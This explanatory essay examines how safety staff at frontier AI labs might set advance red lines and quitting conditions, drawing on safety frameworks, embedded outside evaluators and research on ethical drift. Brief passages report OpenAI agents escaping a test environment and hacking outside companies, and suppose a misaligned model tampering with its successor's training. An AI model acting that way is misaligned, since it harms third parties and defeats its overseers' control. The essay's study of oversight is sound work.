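# Precommitted red lines and quitting conditions for safety staff at frontier AI labs

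## What is a quitting condition, and why would safety staff set one in advance?

A quitting condition is a decision an employee makes in advance about what would make them resign, speak out against their employer, or both. A researcher who tests AI models for dangerous abilities might write one like this before the first day of work: "If the company releases a model without the safeguards that its own published policy requires, I will resign within a month and say publicly why." Suppose the company does this two years later. The researcher now has to give notice, even if the work is going well, trusted colleagues think the release was reasonable, and leaving means losing shares the company has promised but not yet handed over. The researcher already decided that such a release was bad enough to leave over, before there was a salary or a team to lose.

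Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Their safety staff work to reduce the risks of their company's AI. Some study how to make models behave as intended. Others measure what a new model could help a criminal do, protect it from theft, or write the company's policies. Some of them think the stakes are extremely high. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

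### What the companies have promised

Many of the commitments that safety staff can hold their company to are in its safety framework, a published policy on which risks call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A framework typically names a capability, such as significantly helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and lists the protections the company plans for models that have it.

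The companies largely write these documents themselves, and they can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary and a "living document". The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Other companies also expect to revise theirs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the intention to update the policy over time among the features these policies share.

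Staff can help shape such a promise and later see it loosened, as happened with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, and the company drafted the framework during that time. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he recalls that the first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at "Critical", the highest level of risk. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models at the top two levels, High and Critical, unless the company could bring the risk down, and OpenAI made that commitment. In April 2025, after Saunders had resigned, OpenAI changed its position. It would now consider releasing a high-risk model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

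The law limits this freedom somewhat. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and make no materially false statements about their compliance. A developer may still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a company probably breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but probably not if it amends the framework first. OpenAI has since added a second document on how its practices fit legal requirements in California and Europe, and it describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

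Outside reviewers think poorly of the frameworks as promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of twelve developers, with a median of about 18 percent, and found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, wrote in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks have "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. An employee who ties a red line to one of these frameworks may therefore be unable to tell whether the company has crossed it.

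### Why people join, and what they worry about

People who fear what AI may do often join frontier labs because they expect to have more influence inside than outside. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that working at Anthropic might be the best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well, though he was not confident of it. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a new member of a lab's safety team gave as the first reason for joining that insiders can see how companies develop and release models. Quitting conditions respond to the worry that these people may then stay whatever the company does. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* raised the possibility that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige shape their beliefs, and that they overestimate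 their influence on others while underestimating others' influence on them. The commenter called such people "frogboiled", after the frog that fails to notice the water warming. If the company changes the employee more than the employee changes the company, the employee's reason for joining no longer holds, and they may find that hard to notice.

Concern about the technology itself is common among staff well beyond the safety teams. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. They warned that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI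 had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

The list of names grew quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the public list, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The letter's own site later showed 1,171 names. Nolan (2026) gave a higher figure the day after publication in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August.

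Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees in February, so its 330 signatories were more than 3 percent of the company. The share who were concerned could be higher, since people can worry without signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so a signature was not an act of protest. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

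The letter contains a single request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories promised nothing about their own conduct, including whether they would leave. lovkush, a blogger on AI safety, thinks lab employees who signed, or who otherwise take catastrophic risk seriously, should go further and regularly state in public what their red lines are and whether they would leave.

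### Red lines, yellow lines and quitting conditions

A red line is an event or act that a person has decided in advance not to accept. For example, an employee might say, "I will not accept the release of a model that failed its safety tests." This leaves open what the employee will do if the model is released. A quitting condition is a red line together with a stated plan to resign, speak out, or both if it is crossed. A yellow line is an event that a person has decided in advance will make them seriously reconsider staying. For example, an employee might say, "If the head of my team resigns over a safety dispute, I will take a week away from work and decide whether to stay." The Forum commenter who worried about frogboiling suggested that lab employees commit publicly to both red and yellow lines.

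Some events fall between red and yellow lines. Saunders lists warning signs that a person can no longer uphold their own principles in a job, such as being in the dark about important information and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. These signs call for judgement, as a yellow line does, but Saunders's default for anyone unsure what to do at that point is to leave.

A person who sets a quitting condition believes that the job is worth doing as things stand and can name circumstances in which it would not be. Other people refuse to work at a lab at all. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues for refusal by asking who can notice that their efforts are failing and will then stop scaling up AI until they understand it better. It concludes that every major lab fails this test and that people who join will probably fail it too. Someone who accepts this argument has no use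 for a quitting condition, because they think the reasons to refuse already exist. The disagreement is partly about the companies and partly about whether an employee who has spent some years inside one will still recognise when the condition has been met. If not, a quitting condition may do harm by making the job look safer to take than it is.

### What an employee can do when the event comes

Resignation is only one possible response. An employee can object internally, as Saunders and others did over the draft framework. Anthropic also has a formal channel for staff to report a suspected breach of the RSP, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect whoever made the report from retaliation, and update the board each quarter. An employee can also stay in the job but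 refuse a task, such as working on a particular model or approving a test report they think is misleading.

Reporting to an authority takes the matter outside the company. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that SB 53 allows certain employees to disclose substantial dangers to public safety, or violations of the statute, to California's Attorney General or federal regulators, and bars their employer from retaliating.

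Speaking publicly and resigning are separate acts. Scholars of organisations call leaving "exit" and arguing for change from within "voice". When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, Hubinger confirmed some of Coxon's assertions while still employed there. So did Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and wrote in a personal capacity that employees' concern increases with seniority. Saunders, by contrast, at first planned to leave OpenAI mostly in silence, to avoid causing problems for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. Someone who writes only "I will quit" has decided to leave but not whether to tell anyone why.

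### Who knows of the condition

The simplest form of quitting condition is a private note. It takes little effort to write and the employee can be frank in it, but nobody else will notice if the employee ignores or edits it.

If an employee tells a friend outside the company about their quitting condition, the friend can ask a year later whether it has been met. A manager can ask too, but usually wants the employee to stay and may well pass the information upwards. lovkush recounts a related proposal, from what lovkush calls an extremely shaky memory. At a house party, lovkush suggested that an Anthropic researcher have a conversation every six months, with lovkush or someone else, to explore the researcher's own views about the job. The researcher feared the conversations would be an inquisition. lovkush offered to hold them one to one and on the researcher's terms, but the two parted without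 exchanging contact details.

Publishing a condition gives it the widest audience, and lovkush first suggested doing this. The researcher objected that it would become a checkbox exercise, in which people copy a standard statement with no consequences. lovkush then suggested that employees instead post every six months that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of working at the lab and had decided to stay or to leave. People could copy that too, but lovkush guessed that few would post it without reflecting, whereas someone might honestly post red lines and later change their mind. This is only a guess, but a published list does have this weakness, since it records what a person believed on one day. Staff can also publish only some of their conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic has published a sample of his written conditions and kept the full list to himself.

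Finally, an employee can share the condition with colleagues, who may adopt it too. Colleagues often see the same evidence, including some that outsiders never see, so they can tell one another when the condition is met. They can also act together. But they work under the same pressures, so a friend elsewhere may be quicker to notice that the whole group has changed its standards.

### Two purposes

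A quitting condition can protect the employee's own judgement, and it can influence the employer. Saunders, who writes mainly about judgement, argues that choosing whatever seems best at the time fails when a person's beliefs about the world are wrong or their thinking is corrupt. He wants rules that still guide him when he is "biased, subtly influenced by the people around me, misinformed, or deliberately manipulated". He therefore advises anyone in a race to build a dangerous technology to write down the conditions under which they would stop, along with a plan for stopping. A private note can serve this purpose, because it only has to influence the person who wrote it.

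A quitting condition can influence an employer only if management knows about it. Alex Turner, who wanted to change Google's conduct over government contracts, reasoned in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that if a few hard-to-replace people were ready to quit, it would matter for the business, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, might listen. That could have worked only if Pichai had heard that they were ready to quit and believed it.

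A quitting condition meant to guard judgement has worked if the employee leaves when the event happens, while one meant to influence the company works best if the event never happens and everyone stays. Judging quitting conditions by the number of resignations therefore misses the cases where the threat of quitting succeeded.

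## What should a quitting condition say?

A quitting condition is only useful if the person who wrote it can later tell whether it has been met. The researcher who planned to resign over a release without the required safeguards specified what would trigger the resignation, what to do then, and how quickly. The researcher did not specify what would count as proof that the safeguards were missing, who would decide, or whether the note could be rewritten in the meantime. Someone who wants to stay can use any of these gaps to justify not resigning.

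### The parts of a condition

The trigger is the event that activates the quitting condition. It can be a company decision (such as releasing a model), a new ability in a model, or some harm in the world. Company decisions are the clearest triggers because someone makes them on a particular date and could have decided otherwise. Triggers based on a model's abilities tend to cause arguments over definitions just when the ability appears. For instance, people who had agreed that AI must never copy itself and spread later argued over which experiments counted as self-replication.

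The condition should also specify what evidence would be enough, such as an internal document, two first-hand accounts, or an admission by the company, because people often ask for stronger proof of conclusions they dislike. Early in 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic followed up with the five more optimistic respondents, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view. All five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do it. It did not describe any follow-up with the other eleven. The five may well have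 misunderstood the question, but rechecking their answers alone could lower the number of optimistic answers and never raise it.

Someone has to judge whether the condition has been met. The employee usually knows the most about what happened, but also has the most to lose by finding a breach. A friend outside the company has no shares in it but cannot read its confidential documents. The employee could report whatever facts they are free to share, and the friend could decide whether those facts fit the condition's wording.

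An employee should state in the quitting condition whether they will resign, speak publicly, or both. They can also make their response depend on enough colleagues promising to leave too. A deadline matters because the employee could otherwise keep putting off the decision until after the next meeting. The deadline probably needs two stages, with a couple of weeks for the company to explain or reverse what it did and then a month for the employee to act.

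Finally, the employee needs a rule for changing the condition, since the field moves too fast to forbid all changes. A workable rule is that a change takes effect three months after the employee tells the friend about it and does not apply to events that have already happened.

### Hard and soft conditions

A hard condition is met when a stated event happens, and a soft one when the employee judges that something is true. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who published a sample of his conditions, has both kinds. He would quit if he thought Anthropic was on net bad for the world or if he lost trust in its leaders' integrity, which are both soft conditions. He would also quit if the Long-Term Benefit Trust were abolished without a good replacement, or if Anthropic committed a "severe or willful violation" of the RSP or misled the public about it.

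These last two look more clear-cut, but somebody still has to interpret words like "good" and "severe". One reader asked whether "severe or willful" also applied to misleading the public, or whether any misleading statement would be enough. Readers later disputed whether rewriting the RSP could count as violating it.

Soft conditions cover events that nobody foresaw, which is a large advantage in AI. Their weakness is that the employee who judges whether they have been met has a salary and friends at the company. Hatfield-Dodds partly addresses this by committing beforehand not to count his pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay or keep quiet. A soft condition can also concern something the employee can easily observe. Before joining Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith wrote that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted. Deciding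 whether that has happened still takes judgement, but a friend could look at what he had published and ask him about it.

### Making a vague line testable

Suppose an employee writes, "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously." Almost any conduct is compatible with this, since even a reckless company is likely to have a safety team and publish safety reports. A testable version might be:

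"If the company gives customers, or more than 100 of its own staff, access to a new model before finishing every dangerous-capability test listed in its safety framework as it stood on 1 December 2026, and does not withdraw access within 14 days of my written objection, I will give notice within the next 30 days and say publicly that I left over skipped safety tests."

An outsider with the right documents could check this condition, but it no longer covers much of what the employee cared about. The company could run every test and ignore the results, halve the safety team's computing budget, or push out the people who raise objections, all without triggering the condition.

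The new version can also trigger a resignation for no good reason. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for autonomous AI research that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability, and Anthropic said it would probably stop running them. An employee who had promised to resign if Anthropic skipped any test might have had to leave over one that was no longer useful.

Companies face the same difficulty when they write their own safety frameworks. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these frameworks, considered a model that could guide a novice in building a weapon of mass destruction. The ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they succeeded, but nobody could do that responsibly. A laboratory exercise with a harmless substitute would come close, but it is slow and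 expensive. So developers mostly use quicker tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these probably could not advise a weapon-maker, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the vague line as a soft condition and add two or three testable conditions for the cases the employee fears most. The employee would have to act if any testable condition were met, and could still judge that the company had crossed the vague line if none were.

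### Keeping to the wording

An employer can also do what the employee feared without meeting the condition, sometimes without knowing the condition exists. The easiest way is to change the document the condition refers to. If a red line concerns breaches of the safety framework, the company can amend the framework and then release a model that would have breached the old version. Naming a dated version, as in the example above, closes this loophole, though the employee may then have to defend an old text that nobody at the company still uses.

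Another way is to keep an institution and let it lose its influence. One critic told Hatfield-Dodds that the Trust had strong formal powers but seemed to exercise little real oversight, and that Anthropic's leaders had a lot of influence over whom it appointed to the board. Hatfield-Dodds replied that influence is very different from control. He pointed out that the Trust can appoint a majority of the board and that nobody can remove that right without its approval. But even if the critic were right and the trustees never again disagreed with management, the Trust would still exist, so a condition about its abolition would not be met.

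Alex Turner expected something similar when he was trying to stop Google from signing a military contract without limits on autonomous weapons. He thought a demand as loose as "don't sign a bad deal" would probably produce a bad contract that merely looked better. So he drafted 25 pages, including an auditing procedure and contract terms that named the uses to exclude. Few employees will do that for a private note. An easier protection is to write the purpose next to the trigger, for example "I care about this because the trustees can overrule the chief executive", and to count any step that defeats the purpose as meeting the condition. This requires some judgement, but on a narrower question than whether the company takes safety seriously.

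### Too early or too late

The most useful triggers are events bad enough to justify leaving and early enough that the company can still change course. An employee who threatens to resign if a safety report comes out a week late will probably not be believed, because few people give up a good job over so little. A threat to resign if a model escapes human control is much easier to believe, but resigning at that point may achieve nothing.

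Even a trigger tied to a model's release may come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its public release. For instance, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. An employee who worries mainly about these risks should tie the condition to internal use.

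Karnofsky's primer recommends leaving a buffer, so that a company has to act when tests suggest a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. An employee can do the same by choosing an earlier trigger, such as the company setting a release date before it has finished the safeguards. An earlier trigger will cause more false alarms, since many companies that set such a date will finish the safeguards in time.

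### How often would a trigger be wrong?

A simple calculation shows how quickly false alarms add up. Suppose safety staff across the industry face 1,000 occasions on which their company may have broken a safety commitment, and 200 of these are serious breaches. Suppose also that a typical trigger fires in 70 percent of the serious cases and 10 percent of the others. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real rates.

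The trigger then fires in 140 of the 200 serious cases and in 80 of the 800 others. If everyone kept their word, 80 of the 220 resignations, or 36 percent, would be over something that was not a serious breach.

An employee could require a second check before acting, such as a colleague separately reaching the same view. If each check is triggered in 70 percent of serious cases and 10 percent of other cases, and their errors are independent, both are triggered in 49 percent of serious cases and 1 percent of the others. The employee could instead act when either check is triggered.

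| When the employee acts | Serious breaches caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 | Share of firings that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check fires | 140 | 80 | 36% |
| Both checks fire | 98 | 8 | 8% |
| Either check fires | 182 | 152 | 46% |

Compared with acting on one check, requiring both prevents 72 mistaken resignations but misses another 42 serious breaches. Requiring both is better only if missing a breach is less than about 1.7 times as bad as resigning by mistake (72 divided by 42). Someone who thinks the company might cause a catastrophe will probably consider a missed breach much worse than that, and should then act on one check. Someone who thinks their daily work prevents a lot of harm might not set the ratio so high.

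The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 5 percent of the cases were serious, a single check would be mistaken 73 percent of the times it triggered the condition. The second check also helps less when the two people have read the same memo or talked to each other first. If the second check repeated half of the first's false alarms, 29 percent of the cases in which both checks triggered would still be mistaken. A colleague on another team who has seen different evidence is therefore a better second check than one at the next desk.

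### Yellow lines and regular statements

An employee can respond differently to different alarms. One check could be enough to trigger a yellow line, which commits the employee only to reconsidering, while resignation requires both checks. False alarms then lead to a week of thought instead of the loss of a job, and fewer serious breaches go unnoticed.

The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who proposed public red and yellow lines in 2025 also suggested ways to make leaving easier. Lab employees could live well below their salary and save most of the difference, so that they don't need the job to maintain their standard of living. They could also make sure they have enough friends and support outside the lab. In the calculation above, a person with savings loses less by resigning mistakenly, so they can set a more sensitive trigger. The commenter also wanted employees to have a plan for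 checking, as objectively as possible, whether the company was influencing them, but asked what such a plan would look like and accepted that nothing might work.

lovkush's six-monthly public statement uses the calendar instead of a trigger. The Anthropic researcher who disliked both published red lines and regular private conversations tried to turn the idea around, and began to ask how lovkush would feel about a six-monthly discussion of the big things in lovkush's own life. The researcher did not finish the question, because both of them could see that the answer was yes, it would be useful.

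A regular statement can catch problems that no trigger anticipated, and a missed date is easy to notice. But it sets no standard for quitting, so someone whose standards have slipped can reflect sincerely every six months and decide to stay each time. The statement would be stronger if the employee also said whether any of their written conditions had been met and whether they had changed any since the last statement. They could do this without publishing the conditions.

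### Are lines drawn years ahead in the wrong place?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, came to doubt fixed lines after he failed to win DeepMind a separate legal structure within Google. Turner quotes him as saying that with principles set years in advance, "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He decided it was better to earn trust inside Google and take part in the discussion when a safety question came up.

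Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it because his wife co-founded it, has given more specific reasons. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, the host asked what level of AI capability would lead Anthropic to stop development. Karnofsky, answering for himself, declined to name one. He saw no good reason to pause if there were a strong enough case that a very capable AI was not trying to take over and would do more good than harm. He would not want to be part of it if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In the cases between these, where nobody knows what the AI wants, he thought the decision should depend on what a pause would achieve, such as whether it would create the political will for regulation or only make the company look ridiculous.

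He takes a similar view of how to judge a company. He would go through perhaps 20 things Anthropic had done and look at them together. He would never tell a recruit to rely on a single policy or governance mechanism and leave as soon as it had a problem.

In an interview, Hassabis described Google's principles as a matter of weighing benefits against harms. Turner replied that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. "One cannot violate a 'principle' of 'I'll decide when I see it,'" he wrote. He also argued that an insider with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a governance board would, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. A red line does not work if its author may redraw it at the moment of decision, when they have the most reason to move it.

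The objection is strongest for lines that depend on forecasts about technology, since a capability that seemed alarming in 2023 may be ordinary and well controlled by 2026. It is much weaker for lines about conduct. An employee can decide years ahead not to accept executives lying to the board about a test result or punishing someone for reporting a breach, because whether they did so does not depend on how AI develops. Even Karnofsky came close to a red line when he named a combination of great capability and signs of malice that would make him stop. An employee could write that down, and give any line about capabilities an expiry date to force a review before a crisis.

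### Could outside evaluators establish a breach?

Since late 2026, outside evaluators have been working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In principle, they could supply two things most employees lack, access to evidence from across the company and a judge who does not work for it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that such evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

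This kind of access matters because many breaches would not show up in the finished model. A tester who has only the model cannot tell whether the company monitored it everywhere it was used. Outside reviewers may have little information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review, was based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it redacted nothing.

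METR then used its greater access to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether the company had kept a promise. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. If METR reported a breach on the same terms, an employee's friend could learn the conclusion but might be unable to check it.

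The arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine alignment and control methods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Either team might come across a broken commitment, but neither is assigned to look for one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

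Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and can lose any authority it has over Anthropic if Anthropic decides to take it back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat an evaluator's silence as proof that nothing is wrong, but weaker reasons to dismiss a report of a breach, since friendship with the company's staff would make evaluators reluctant to publish one.

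Evaluators would be most useful to someone with a quitting condition if they checked specific statements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this for the risk that AI systems secretly work against their developers. The company would make specific safety claims, and the evaluators would try to verify or falsify them. They could settle a claim such as "We finished these tests before staff began using the model." The employee would still have to judge whether a breach was severe or whether leaders can still be trusted.

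An employee can also write a condition about how the company treats outside evaluators. If it ended their access early, or stopped them from disclosing that it had redacted their findings, people outside the company would probably find out, and no one would need confidential documents to confirm it. This would make a good yellow line, because the company might have an innocent reason, but the employee would still have lost one of the few independent sources of evidence about the company.

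## Do rules written in advance resist gradual drift?

An employee may work at a company for years before a quitting condition becomes relevant, and both the employee and the company can change a lot in that time. Much of this change is likely to be drift, which is gradual change in steps that are each too small to prompt a response. The main argument for writing a condition down is that its wording stays the same while people change.

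### How drift works

Suppose a company has a rule that nobody uses a new model until it has passed its safety tests. When the tests run late, the company gives staff the model two days early. A few people object, but nothing goes wrong. The next model reaches staff a week early, and people compare the week with the two days they have already accepted. Their colleagues seem comfortable with it, so objecting feels fussier than it did the first time. By the fifth model, half the team is new and has never seen the original rule followed. The company may now be doing something that everyone would have refused at the start, without anyone having decided to allow it.

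A limit written in advance can catch a gradual rise in risk that an employee would miss by judging each step separately. Suppose the risk from a company's conduct starts at 0 and rises by 2 units at each step, and an employee objects only to a jump of at least 3 units. The risk reaches 12 after six steps, and the employee never objects. If the employee had written down a limit of 10 before joining, the company would pass it at the sixth step. The table shows two other cases.

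| What the employee compares the current risk with | When the employee objects |
|---|---|
| The risk one step earlier (objects to a rise of 3 or more) | Never |
| The risk two steps earlier (objects to a rise of 3 or more) | Second step |
| A fixed limit of 10 | Sixth step |
| A limit that starts at 10 and goes up by 2 at every step | Never |

The fixed limit works, but only after five steps without a response. Someone with a slightly longer memory reacts much sooner, because the risk rises by 4 over any two steps. An employee could get this benefit by writing a page in their first month on how the company works and rereading it every year. But they would also object to a slow change that levelled off at a harmless 4. In practice nobody can measure risk in units like these, so both methods depend on judgement, which can drift too.

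### Does gradual temptation make people behave worse?

David Welsh and colleagues (2015) tested whether people cheat more if the temptation grows in small steps. They gave 73 students maths problems over three rounds, then let them check their own answers and pay themselves from an envelope of cash. One group earned $2.50 per correct answer throughout. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 in the third. The third group's rate rose from $0.25 to $1.00 to $2.50. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers see who had taken too much. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that students whose rate rose gradually cheated at double the rate of the others. Each group had only about 24 students, so the true effect could be much smaller.

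Welsh and colleagues also measured how much people made excuses for cheating. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, explain that gradual increases in pay led to more excuses, which led to more cheating. Asking people to think beforehand about an outcome they wanted to avoid, and how they would avoid it, reduced the effect. Writing a quitting condition is a fairly similar exercise.

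Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) found that dishonesty can grow even when the temptation does not steadily increase. They showed 55 people pictures of jars of pennies and asked them to advise a partner on how much money was inside. The advisers' exaggerations grew over 60 trials when exaggerating paid the adviser, but not when it paid the partner at the adviser's expense. The researchers also scanned 25 people's brains and found that regions linked to emotion responded less to a lie of a given size as lying was repeated. A bigger drop in this response predicted a bigger increase in the next lie.

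Dan Ariely co-wrote both this study and the 2025 paper. Journals have retracted two of his other papers over problems with the data, which is a reason for caution about these two but does not show that anything is wrong with them.

Other researchers have found the opposite pattern. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reported four experiments in which people were more likely to commit serious corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had started with minor corruption. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* describes an experiment in which lying seemed, if anything, to decline over time. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) combined the research on how one moral or immoral act affects the next. They described mixed results, in which people sometimes continue as they began and sometimes switch, as if to balance the first act.

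Max Bazerman has said he no longer stands by the claims of a 2009 paper he wrote with Francesca Gino, which reported that people accept other people's misconduct more readily when it worsens gradually. The paper would otherwise be the most relevant experimental evidence here, because an employee mostly watches what others do. Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for their joint work, that he had taken part in a replication that failed. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies. The Harvard Crimson reported that a Harvard Business School investigation of her work found that she had committed academic misconduct, which she denies.

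Some evidence suggests that people's own conduct can get worse in small steps, but it is mixed, and the best-known evidence that people tolerate gradual drift in others can no longer be relied on. The case for writing down a red line in advance rests more on how little effort it takes than on proof that people will drift without one.

### Do people defy authority when they expect to?

A quitting condition is partly a prediction of what its author will do under pressure. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) tested how good such predictions are. In their experiment, described in Fischer and Gollwitzer's *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (2023), a researcher told students that a sensory deprivation study had caused panic and hallucinations in earlier participants. He then asked them to recommend it to fellow students as exciting, without mentioning the harm. The students could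 comply, refuse, or report him to an ethics committee by leaving a form in a postbox in the room.

Of 149 participants, 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported him. The researchers asked another 138 people what they would do in this situation, and only 4 percent thought they would comply. Personality measures did not distinguish those who complied from those who refused or reported. People who feel sure they would speak up therefore have reason to doubt it.

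Fischer and Gollwitzer found a similar gap when they compared a handful of studies. More than 60 percent of people said they would report wrongdoing in an imagined scenario, while fewer than 40 percent did so in staged situations or in games with real money. They caution that the methods differ in other ways. Saying you would report someone also carries no risk.

The experiment shows that good intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. It doesn't show whether a written plan would have helped, because none of the 149 students had decided beforehand what to do if a researcher asked them to mislead people.

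### Does deciding in advance help?

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on if-then plans ("if this happens, I will do that"), which have the same form as a quitting condition. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people achieved their goals. With an effect of that size, the average person with a plan does better than about 74 percent of people without one. In 2024, Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague reviewed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66.

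Not every large test of if-then plans has found a benefit. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) studied 877 gym members and asked some of them to choose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks. Those members went to the gym no more often than the others. More importantly, most of this research concerns things people want to do but forget or put off. An employee whose quitting condition has been met is unlikely to forget it but may no longer want to leave, and there is much less evidence that an if-then plan helps with that.

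Research on self-imposed deadlines now looks like weaker support than it once did. In 2002, Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch studied 99 professionals writing three short papers and 60 students proofreading three texts, and reported that people did better with evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else than with deadlines they chose themselves. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment and found that the deadlines made almost no difference.

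Three researchers who run the blog Data Colada then examined the original data and concluded that someone had tampered with or fabricated it. Wertenbroch agreed that much or all of the data was false and asked the journal to retract the paper, which it did on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely wrote in *An Update* (2026) that he could not answer the questions about it from his surviving records or memory. The 2002 paper is no longer usable as evidence for precommitment. The failed replication is not strong evidence against precommitment either, since a proofreading deadline has little in common with a promise to resign.

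Simply reminding people of their principles does not seem to help much. In an experiment that Ariely and his colleagues published in 2008, people who had a chance to cheat claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average if they had just recalled the Ten Commandments. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories. In their main analysis, which covered 19 of those laboratories and 4,674 people, the reminded group claimed 0.11 more puzzles, close to no difference. An employee who rereads a list of values every year might benefit just as little. A specific trigger and a friend who asks about it could still work better, but these experiments did not test that.

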